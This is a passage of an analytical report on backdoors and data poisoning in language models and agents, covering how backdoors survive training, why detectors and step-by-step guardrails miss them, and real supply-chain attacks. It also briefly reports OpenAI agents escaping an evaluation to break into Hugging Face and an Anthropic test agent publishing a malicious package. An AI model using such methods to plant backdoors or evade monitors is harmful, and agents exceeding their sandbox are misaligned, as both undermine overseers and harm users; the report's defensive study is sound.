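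| Model size | With the new backdoor | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the drop in the backdoors' success, and the small changes during reinforcement learning could be chance. A buyer might have rejected the 30-billion-parameter model anyway, because adding the backdoor cut the share of test tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%. The two smaller models showed no such loss. An attacker can also harden a backdoor against the buyer's training. When Zhan and colleagues did this to the 7-billion-parameter model before release, the backdoor still succeeded in 76% of tests after that training. The hospital therefore can't assume that its own fine-tuning will remove a backdoor from a model supplied by an untrusted source.

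### Why the results conflict

The sharpest disagreement is between two studies that each poisoned 0.1% of their tokens. Hu and colleagues' backdoor remained strong after post-training, while Graf and colleagues' planted preference almost disappeared.

One likely reason is the trigger. Clean data can contradict a general preference for one brand, for example through balanced product comparisons, just as it can contradict false beliefs in pretraining. It is much less likely to contain either of the triggers Hu and colleagues used.

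The poisoned text also differed. At 0.1%, Hu and colleagues needed about 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens, spread over 10,000 topics. Graf and colleagues used 40 handwritten examples per run. If each was about 50 tokens long, their largest model trained on each one roughly 26,000 times. A model can almost memorise repeated text without learning anything general enough to survive a new chat format. The difference between stating and showing explains less here, because plain text without speaker labels worked worst for Graf and colleagues. With that format, fine-tuning left no increase in their largest model.

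The two measures can also make similar changes look very different. Suppose a poisoned model gives the attacker's answer 10% of the time and the alternative the other 90%. Graf and colleagues compare the probabilities of the two answers, so they would count this as a failure. Counting any success in 32 attempts would give a success rate of about 97%. The difference in measures cannot explain the whole conflict, however, because the ordinary trigger worked in about half of single attempts.

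The difference in the amount of poison matters less in this comparison than in the one with the 250-document study. Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens, roughly half the 100 million that Hu and colleagues used. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, close to the 500,000 at which the rare-trigger command survived in only 0.07% of attempts. Enough poison to plant a simple backdoor may therefore be far too little to leave a useful attack in a finished agent.

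A gibberish backdoor might do better at that amount. In the 2024 experiments, it clearly survived post-training when 1 million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) were poisoned. Zhang and colleagues did not report a clear effect at 100,000 tokens, the next amount down. The later study's 420,000 tokens fall between these amounts, so existing results do not show whether its backdoor would have survived.

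The two recent studies also seem to disagree about the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor worked better in larger models, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the planted preference. Both findings may be right, because the first study measured how well the attack worked at the end, without a usable baseline, and the second measured how much of the original effect remained. A larger model could also learn a triggered rule more thoroughly but lose a general preference more easily with further training.

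### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could settle much of this by varying one thing at a time while keeping the base model and post-training the same. They would plant two behaviours, a harmless stand-in for the attacker's command and a preference for a brand, each with and without a trigger. They would teach each version through either varied documents that state a rule or a few repeated examples, using either 500,000 or 100 million poisoned tokens, for a total of 16 combinations.

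The most informative test would compare a brand preference that appears only with a trigger to the same preference without one. If only the triggered preference survived, the trigger would be the likely cause. If both survived when taught through varied documents and faded when taught through repeated examples, the design of the poison would matter more than the trigger. The researchers would need to record the probability of the attacker's response before and after every stage of training, because answers alone aren't a fair test of a model that hasn't learned the chat format. They should also report single-attempt success rates for the finished models.

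With three training runs for each combination, the experiment would need 48 models. Hu and colleagues took 3.7 days on eight processors to pretrain a model with 1.7 billion parameters, so pretraining 48 models of that size would take about 11 days on 16 eight-processor machines. Three runs might not be enough, since the ordinary trigger's single-attempt rate at that size ranged from 1.5% to 25.7% between runs.

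Experiments on small models would still leave doubt about commercial models, which are trained for much longer. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this stage affects poisoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs and check whether they still work at the end of training. Because the developers would already know the triggers, this would be far easier than finding a backdoor that someone else planted.

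## Whether a tampered model can be detected

A developer who plants a harmless backdoor as a test knows which trigger to try later, but a hospital that downloads a model from a public repository doesn't know the trigger, or whether there is one. It has the model's parameters, or weights, but not the training data. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an outside auditor with the same access. It assumes the auditor knows what the attacker wanted the model to do, which the hospital would also have to guess.

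### Malicious code and malicious weights

A downloaded model can contain malicious code that runs when someone loads the file, a backdoor in its weights, or both. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that the code is ordinary malware, and a scanner can look for it before anyone loads the file. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the software company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, a large public repository. That is less than 0.04%, although a scanner can count only the code it recognises.

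A malware scanner can't detect a backdoor in a model's weights, because the file holds the same kind of numbers as a clean model's, in the same layout. A signature check won't detect it either if the publisher signed the model after the tampering.

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that this makes models harder to inspect than even compiled programs, which analysts can take apart to work out everything they do. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that the real problem is integrity, and that buyers need a verified history of the model, training that others can reproduce, and evidence of any change to the file. Such records would expose a swapped or altered model, but not poisoned pages in the original crawl. Without them, the hospital can only examine the model itself.

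### How easily someone can alter a model

In 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, altered an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). According to Digital Trends, she first fine-tuned it to change its JavaScript coding conventions, even when the user told it not to. She then taught it to write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, and ten poisoned examples were enough to make it do this reliably. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones.

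This was a demonstration, and the article gives no success rate or number of tests. The demonstration also involved someone who controlled the fine-tuning, as any uploader does, so it provides little evidence about poisoning through the web. But it shows that an uploader does not need much money or a large team.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025, since revised) tested three ways to backdoor an agent through its supply chain. In each, the trigger was meant to make the agent send a user's private information to the attacker's server. The agents performed customer-service tasks for an online shop and web-browsing tasks.

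In the most direct attack, the attacker supplies some of the examples used to fine-tune the agent. With about 4,000 clean customer-service examples, adding 40 poisoned ones had no effect, but the attack succeeded 1% of the time with 80 and 97% of the time with 100. On the web tasks, with about 45,000 clean examples, the attack began to work at 225 poisoned ones and succeeded 99% of the time at 454. These rates are averages in which each run counts separately, so they do not depend on giving the attacker several tries.

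An attacker can also publish a model that already has the backdoor, which the victim then fine-tunes on clean data. In Boisvert and colleagues' tests, the attack still succeeded in more than 90% of customer-service tests and all web tests after this fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues had found that clean fine-tuning cut a similar backdoor's success to between 7% and 20%. The difference may come from the amount of poisoned data, since Boisvert and colleagues made their starting models with 25% or 50% poisoned data, but neither team tested this. Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded an agent only for completing its task. The agent completed about ten percentage points more tasks, but the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time because the agent could leak the data and still complete its task.

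The remaining route requires no access to the training data. Developers often have a strong model carry out tasks on websites, then train a cheaper model on the record of its actions. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in a web page or a tool's output, a technique called prompt injection. The stronger model obeyed them, and its record became a poisoned training example. After training, the cheaper model obeyed the same instructions in 100% of customer-service tests and 92% of web tests, up from 17% and 41% before.

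The researchers also ran the directly poisoned data through four guardrail models, which developers use to flag unsafe content. The table shows how much poisoned and clean data each flagged.

| Guardrail | Web: poisoned | Web: clean | Customer service: poisoned | Customer service: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 0.62% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
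| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% | 9.32% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged clean data more often than poisoned data in both settings. In customer service, it flagged conversations for containing addresses and card numbers, which are normal there. The best result came from AprielGuard on the web data with hidden instructions, where it caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples and flagged no clean ones. It still missed more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, which is between the 225 at which the direct attack began to work and the 454 at which it was nearly certain to succeed.

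### What an alarm is worth

Whether a detector is useful to the hospital depends on both of its error rates and on how common tampering is. Suppose attackers have tampered with 1% of the models in a repository, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are tampered and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model is tampered is therefore

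80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%.

If the detector stays silent, the chance falls from 1% to 20 / (20 + 9,405), or about 0.2%.

Written as odds, the calculation shows which property of the detector matters:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of tampered models flagged / share of clean models flagged).

The ratio here is 80/5, or 16, which raises the odds that the model has been tampered with from 1 to 99 to 16 to 99, or about 14%. If tampered and clean models pass an ordinary capability test equally often, the ratio is 1, and a pass leaves the chance of tampering at 1%. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, the backdoored models answered about 88% of questions correctly without the trigger, the same as before they were poisoned.

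A 14% chance that the flagged model has been tampered with would be reason enough for the hospital to choose another, if a comparable one were available. The repository's owner has a harder decision, because deleting every flagged model would remove about six clean ones for each tampered one. A second detector with the same error rates would raise the chance to 72% if it also flagged the model and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. Two detectors that look for the same sign would tend to fail on the same models, so the second would add much less.

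These results depend on the assumed 1% rate of tampering, which is only an illustration. If attackers had tampered with one model in 10,000, the chance that a model with a single alarm was compromised would be about 0.16%.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor in a model. The detector tries candidate inputs, measures how strongly each one pushes the model towards some unusual output, and adjusts the best candidates until one works or the search fails. The method suits image classifiers with few possible answers.

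IARPA's TrojAI programme, which ran competitions between detection methods from 2020, found this arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, though it needed a lot of computing power. Reese and colleagues report that methods developed for images often failed on language and took significant work to adapt. They conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and newer triggers are subtle. For example, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token triggers.

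*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid most of the search for a backdoor's trigger. The method works because backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that planted the backdoor.

1. They give the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and let it continue the text. They repeat this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. Some outputs reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
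2. Software groups similar outputs and collects the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. They place each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. They test the ten best-scoring fragments. If any of them changes the model's replies enough, they classify the model as backdoored.

The score for a fragment x is an average over prompts p:

L(x) = average of [γA(x, p) + δE(x, p) + ζD(x, p)].

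A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the fragment, meaning how strongly the fragment affects the way the model processes them. It tends to be low for a trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the rest of the prompt. E measures how unpredictable the output is, and drops when a trigger forces a particular reply. D is the scaled average log probability of the reply the model would have given without the fragment, and it also drops because a trigger makes that reply unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term, and the fragments with the lowest totals are the most likely triggers.

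In tests, the method detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced one fixed reply. In the five it missed, the trigger was either absent from the collected fragments or not among the ten highest-scoring candidates. The method also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code in response to a trigger, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

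Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even a method that flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. This uncertainty affects how much the hospital can trust an alarm. If 1% of models are tampered with and the method catches 88% of them, a flagged model has a 47% chance of having been tampered with if the false-alarm rate is 1%, but only a 4% chance if it is 20%.

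Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on their models. BAIT, which searches for a suspicious output instead of a trigger, caught 77% of the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B models, while the new method caught 83%. ICLScan caught 42%, even though the researchers had given it the exact behaviour to look for.

Many backdoors respond to fragments of their trigger, so testers often don't need to find the exact one. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, and further training on clean data may partly have the same effect, as it did for Souly and colleagues.

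The method works best when the attacker has fine-tuned the model to give a fixed reply to fixed words. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's starting assumption on a backdoor that responded to a user's obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting instead of 510, so it did not cover the whole method, but the result suggests that a model may leak little about a trigger that is a subject or an attitude.

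*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors triggered by the length of the input rather than its wording, and BAIT failed to detect them. With such a backdoor, the hospital's assistant could answer short questions normally but misbehave whenever a nurse pasted in a long referral letter. Collecting suspicious phrases would not find the backdoor, because no phrase triggers it.

### Inspecting weights and internal activity

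Weight analysis compares the statistics of a model's parameters with those of reference models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast because it doesn't run the model. In TrojAI's tests, it worked best on small models for which the teams had reference models. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to distinguish from normal variation.

A related method, Watch the Weights, subtracts the original model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's and uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to find the main directions of change. It then runs the model on clean examples to measure how strongly the model's internal activity normally follows those directions, and flags any later task where that activity falls outside the normal range. Boisvert and colleagues found that it caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service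 tasks and all harmless web tasks. In the odds formula, the customer-service result gives a ratio of 100/97, so an alarm barely changes the odds of an attack.

They blame the clean examples used for calibration, which differed from the tasks the agent later performed. The hospital would face the same problem, because it cannot collect a full sample of normal questions before staff have used the assistant. It would also need the original model and would have to trust that the original was clean.

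*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports similar trouble with a scanner that could rate models as backdoored, suspicious or clean. In an initial test, it rated all three tampered models as backdoored and all five clean ones as suspicious. If the hospital rejected only models rated backdoored, it would have made no mistakes on this small sample, but if it required a clean rating, it would have rejected all eight models.

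Measuring a running model's internal activity has produced better results. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the differences in activity between contrasting pairs of prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that recognised when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Some of these probes worked even though their training pairs did not contain the trigger.

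However, a probe can raise an alarm only when the trigger is present, so it helps more with monitoring a model in use than with checking a downloaded model. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a buyer doesn't have. The sleeper agents also came from a controlled experiment.

False alarms add up quickly in continuous monitoring. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tested a detector on models that process both images and text. On one task, it caught 92.4% of triggered inputs and flagged 9.93% of clean ones. On another, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and flagged 2.6% of clean ones. If the hospital's staff asked 2,000 questions a day, even the lower rate would produce about 52 false alarms daily. The researchers calibrated the detector for the kind of backdoor they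 tested, so another kind might evade it more often.

Finding the internal features that detect a trigger does not necessarily make it possible to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Using known triggers, the study separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly by the models' internal features. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the change of language, so turning them off could leave the backdoor working.

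### Watching behaviour

The hospital could instead judge the assistant by its actions. Boisvert and colleagues tested this approach by having guardrail models inspect an agent's inputs and actions while it worked. On customer-service tasks, the attack with hidden instructions succeeded 100% of the time without a guardrail and with each of the two they tested. On web tasks, one guardrail reduced the attack's success rate from 92% to 85%, and the other did not reduce it.

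The researchers attribute this to guardrails that check each step in isolation. Sending a customer's details to an outside service may be a normal part of the job, and is suspicious only when the customer's request doesn't call for it. A monitor would have to compare each action with the whole conversation and the user's goal.

A method called STRIP looks for triggers by making altered copies of an input, running the model on each, and measuring how much the outputs vary. The outputs for a normal input should vary, while a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's answer. *MetaBackdoor* shows that this can fail when the trigger is the input's length. If the copies are too short to reliably cross the length threshold that activates the backdoor, the backdoored model's outputs vary about as much as a clean model's.

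Attackers can also design triggers to look ordinary. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes earlier research that spread triggers over several parts of a prompt, and a system that used language models to write trigger phrases that evaded GPT-based detectors. A reviewer searching the hospital's logs for odd strings would probably miss such triggers.

### Changing the weights after the check

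Even a perfect check of the file covers only the copy the hospital examined. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that changes a model's weights in a server's memory while the model runs. The file on disk stays the same, so its hash still matches. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. In another test, the researchers greatly increased the probability a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

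The attack takes less than a minute, but it has demanding preconditions. The attacker generally has to be on a network with access to either a data processing unit (a chip that helps run a data centre) or a baseboard management controller (a small computer for managing servers remotely). Certain security settings also have to be off. Access to the data processing unit then lets the attacker read and change the machine's memory, including the model's weights.

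Eclypsium used an Nvidia computing platform, though its researchers say the attack could apply to other hardware. An Nvidia spokesperson said the company found nothing in the scenarios that was new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them. Two independent hardware specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible, and one said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks.

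Nvidia's reply and the specialists' comments both suggest that tampering with a model's weights in memory is a familiar server-security problem with a new target. Backdoor scanners could in principle examine those weights, but an attacker could change them again after the scan. A hospital that rents its computing can't check the memory protections itself, so it has to ask the cloud provider which ones are switched on.

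## Attacks recorded outside the laboratory

Researchers staged nearly all the attacks on models described so far, including Eclypsium's attack on a model's memory. Criminals have also attacked the AI data supply chain, mostly by putting malicious code into software packages that AI applications share with other programs. The affected companies have confirmed several of these cases in detail. The evidence that planted web content has changed what chatbots say is weaker. The best-known case of outsiders corrupting a deployed chatbot's learning dates from 2016.

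### Worms in package registries

In September 2025, a self-replicating program called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, some of them from the security company CrowdStrike. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) put the number above 500, citing two security companies, and described how the infection spread:

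1. A developer installs an infected package, and the malicious code runs on the developer's machine.
2. The code searches the machine for passwords, keys and access tokens (strings that let a program log in on someone's behalf).
3. It sends what it finds to the attacker and also posts it in a public repository on GitHub, a site where developers store code.
4. It logs in to npm as the developer, adds itself to the developer's other packages and publishes the altered versions.

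Anyone who installed one of the altered versions started the cycle again. Once the worm was running, it could spread without exploiting a flaw in npm, because a stolen token gave the attacker the same access its owner had.

A simple formula shows what determines whether such a worm grows. The number of further packages that one infected package leads to is roughly

R = n × s × k,

where n is the number of installations before someone removes the package, s the share of those machines that hold a usable publishing token, and k the number of packages each token can alter. Suppose 10,000 machines install the package, one in 2,000 holds a token, and each token gives access to four packages. Then R is 20, and the infection grows quickly. If the registry removes the package after 400 installations, R falls to 0.8 and the infection dies out. Fast removal therefore protects more than the people who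 would have installed that one package.

*How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives a much larger figure for Shai-Hulud of up to 25,000 compromised projects, apparently because it counts software that used the infected packages. Shai-Hulud did not single out AI developers, but it matters to them because their applications depend on the same registries as other software.

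### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. LiteLLM lets an application use many companies' language models through one interface. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) both confirm the attack.

LiteLLM's release process used Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities, which attackers had compromised five days before the LiteLLM attack. PyPI attributes the LiteLLM attack to a token exposed through Trivy, while LiteLLM says only that it believes this was the origin. The attacker uploaded the malicious versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. The public source code was unchanged, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the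 attack to a wider campaign that also reached telnyx, another Python package, on 27 March.

The malicious versions of LiteLLM collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an outside server. LiteLLM was a good target because a program that connects to several model providers usually needs a key for each.

LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the danger lasted. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI estimates that people and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 installations of all versions together, so the longer period fits the download count better. The longer period would produce about 258,000 installations. The 119,000 downloads are 46% of that total, which agrees with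 PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations fetch the newest version.

The number of victims is unknown, because download counts may include many downloads by one automated system. LiteLLM reports that customers who ran its official container image (a bundle of the software and everything it needs to run) were not affected, because the image specified exact package versions. Other developers may have installed the malware without choosing LiteLLM, because some frameworks for building agents install LiteLLM automatically.

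According to Trend Micro, a bug in the malware made it keep starting new processes until the machine crashed. FutureSearch sent PyPI the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. FutureSearch (2026) also writes that the project owner's account closed the public discussion of the problem while hundreds of bots flooded it with spam.

PyPI recommends that developers wait before installing a new version, for example for three days. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious releases, since telnyx, the one available longer, was up for less than four hours. Like pinning, waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises having a process for installing urgent fixes sooner.

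### Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma

A new worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, appeared in April 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, it began with packages related to the software company SAP, and its largest wave came in mid-May. During that wave, on 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes. The packages were from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building web applications.

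InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's own account of the attack. A day before the packages were compromised, an attacker proposed a harmless-looking change to TanStack's code. An automated system ran the proposal with more permissions than it should have had, which let the attacker leave malicious files in a cache that the release system also used. When the maintainers later released unrelated work, the release system loaded those files. The malware then obtained a short-lived publishing token and used it to publish infected versions of the packages.

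GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), a security advisory, confirms that the malicious versions were released under TanStack's genuine identity and that nobody had altered the publishing instructions. This is an example of the weakness in signatures described earlier, because the packages were malicious despite their genuine origin. Less than six weeks before, PyPI had advised developers to replace permanent tokens with short-lived ones. Short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do later, but they didn't help TanStack because the malware was already inside the release system.

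Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack acknowledged that detection might have taken much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some of the project's tests.

The May wave also reached AI companies. The security company Aikido counted at least 169 infected packages, including the Python package of the French model developer Mistral AI, according to The Stack. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the malware affected two employees' devices and that the attackers took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to prove its apps are genuine, so the company replaced them and told Mac users to update. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data or altered its software. OpenAI was already introducing a minimum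 age for new packages, but the two devices had not yet received that setting. The software company Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) also confirms an intrusion, which it describes as limited to the company's GitHub environment.

TeamPCP, the group behind the worm, then published its code, so other criminals could start similar campaigns without writing a worm themselves. Researchers consider Miasma, which spread in late May and June, a variant of the worm, according to The Hacker News (2026). (An unrelated tool against AI crawlers is also called Miasma.)

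In *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), Red Hat, a large supplier of business software, traces the Miasma attack on it to a code editor add-on that contained malware and gave the attacker control of a GitHub account. The attacker used that account to infect 32 packages, and also changed settings files so that other developers would be infected when they opened the project folders. Red Hat found no product that it had built or shipped with an infected version.

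The evidence about Microsoft is less complete. Microsoft confirmed that it was investigating, and more than 70 of its GitHub repositories went offline in June. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports one group of researchers' claim that hackers had planted malware to steal credentials when someone opened the code in an AI coding tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. Microsoft says it restored the repositories after a review, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026). One researcher suspects that the attackers still had credentials from a breach of the same project a month earlier, which would fit the pattern of these worms.

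An Anthropic test agent published a malicious package on PyPI during an evaluation, and SC Media reports that the package ran on 15 real systems.

These cases support putting ordinary software security first. Fixed package versions, a short delay before installing new ones and tighter control of tokens would have stopped much of the spread. The attackers wanted credentials, and the accounts above include no reports that they changed a model's parameters or training data. But some of the stolen credentials could have let them do so. For example, a cloud key taken from a developer's machine might give access to a company's stored datasets.

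### Malicious model repositories

Attackers also upload malicious files to Hugging Face. JFrog counted 400 files containing code that runs when someone loads them, so they resemble infected packages more than backdoored models. The count does not measure how many people loaded them.

A breach of the repository could do more harm than a single bad upload, because users already trust the models and datasets there. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 servers that process datasets and gained access to private repositories, according to SC Media. Its summary describes stolen access and an outage but doesn't mention altered datasets. An attacker who wanted to poison popular datasets would seek much the same access.

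### Propaganda written for chatbots

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models reproduce Russian propaganda. Follow-up research by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cited websites associated with the network.

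Studies disagree about how much effect this has. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that the ten chatbots it tested repeated false claims spread by the network 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that in a small test of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's websites.

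The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. Some of NewsGuard's prompts were deliberately leading, or imitated a user who wanted to produce disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the Pravda network mainly when a question concerns a claim that reliable outlets have barely covered. This resembles the hot-dog experiment, in which a single page had no competition. A single percentage for the network's effect therefore isn't very meaningful, because it depends on how many obscure claims the test includes.

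These studies are also poor evidence of data poisoning, because a chatbot that links to a website has usually found it through web search, not learned about it in training. To look for an effect on training, researchers could turn off web search and compare a model whose training data ended before the network published a claim with a later version from the same developer. If only the later model repeated the claim, it might have learned the claim in training. The researchers would still have to rule out other sources, since ordinary news reports and social media posts can repeat the same falsehood.

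It is therefore well established that chatbots have cited the network, but much less certain that the network has changed what any model learned.

### Protest tools

Some opponents of AI poison data openly through Poison Fountain, the service mentioned earlier as a source of deliberately faulty code. Owners of participating websites identify requests from AI crawlers and forward them to the service, which generates a new page for each one.

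In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues report that the developer promotes the service on Reddit and announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026. But the movement around it seems small. The developer wrote more than half of the posts in the service's own forum. Across 25 Reddit communities, the researchers identified 3,312 posts about concrete actions against AI, and only 4.6% of these involved data poisoning. (They mostly counted tools that alter images under a separate heading.)

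Zhang and colleagues found 14 documents from Poison Fountain in Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026. All 14 came from the developer's own site, and the one independent installation they checked did not appear. Ten contained code, and all ten would pass the public code filter, although that filter normally works on code repositories rather than web pages.

The researchers found no Poison Fountain pages in FineWeb, a released training set, but FineWeb uses crawls only up to June 2025, and Poison Fountain did not exist until that December. Poison Fountain targets AI crawlers specifically, so AI companies' private collections could contain far more of it than Common Crawl does.

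There is no evidence yet that any of this has damaged a model. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the material, and 14 documents would probably have no measurable effect. Poison Fountain spreads many unrelated errors without a common trigger, so the 250-document result does not apply to it. Any damage would probably depend on its share of the training data.

### Poisoning a deployed system's learning

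Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is the usual example of an attack on a deployed system's learning. Microsoft designed it to learn from its conversations. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability.

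Microsoft confirmed the attack on its chatbot Tay but did not explain in its apology what Tay had learned. Some of the offensive posts came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, which requires no learning. Strangers clearly misused a chatbot that learned in public, but it is doubtful whether this was data poisoning. Developers of current models usually collect conversations before deciding which ones to train on, so they have a chance to remove offensive material.

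None of the attacks described above, including Shai-Hulud and Poison Fountain, is confirmed to have poisoned the training of a current commercial model. TrojAI's search of public repositories could not cover commercial models such as those behind ChatGPT, because they are not available for that kind of examination.

Confirming a case would also be difficult. Someone would have to notice the behaviour, find out what triggers it, trace it to particular training documents, and show that a person had planted them. Users might manage the first two steps, but for a commercial model, usually only the developer has the data needed for the third. A developer that finds poisoned data may have no obligation to tell anyone.

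### What a low count shows

Counts of known package worms and known training attacks are hard to compare. Malicious code in a popular package runs on thousands of machines, where security companies routinely look for it. Even so, a bug exposed the LiteLLM malware, and broken tests helped expose the attack on TanStack. A backdoor in a model's parameters gives no such sign, and even when it is triggered, the output may look like an ordinary wrong answer. The few poisoning cases in the practitioner surveys are subject to the same doubt.

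A calculation shows how much an absence of known cases can tell us. Suppose that N attacks have taken place and that people have the same chance d of noticing each one, independently of the others. The chance that nobody has noticed any of them is

P(none noticed) = (1 − d)^N.

If d is 10%, the chance of seeing none of 28 attacks is 0.9²⁸ ≈ 5.2%, and the chance of seeing none of 29 is 4.7%. Counting anything with at least a 5% chance as compatible, an empty record is therefore compatible with up to 28 attacks. This result depends heavily on d.

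| Chance of noticing each attack | Most attacks that leave at least a 5% chance of seeing none |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

The 10% is invented. Nobody has measured the real figure, which probably varies a great deal between attacks. A backdoor that produces gibberish would attract attention quickly, while one that recommends a particular inhaler in rare circumstances might never do so. The attacks also may not be independent. If one group had planted the same backdoor in 28 models, people might discover all of them or none. In the extreme case, the chance of seeing none would be 90% instead of 5%.

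The calculation assumes a number of attacks to test whether they could have gone unnoticed, so it is not evidence that any occurred. An empty record is also what we would see if there had been no attacks. With d at 10%, the absence of known cases is about 19 times as likely if there were no attacks as if there were 28. If we had considered those two possibilities equally likely beforehand, the empty record would lower the probability of 28 attacks to about 5%.

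If d is 10%, a single attack would go unnoticed 90% of the time, so finding no confirmed cases is only slightly more likely if there have been no attacks than if there has been one. At that rate, the absence of confirmed cases is a good reason to doubt that poisoning of commercial models is common, but only weak evidence that it has never happened.
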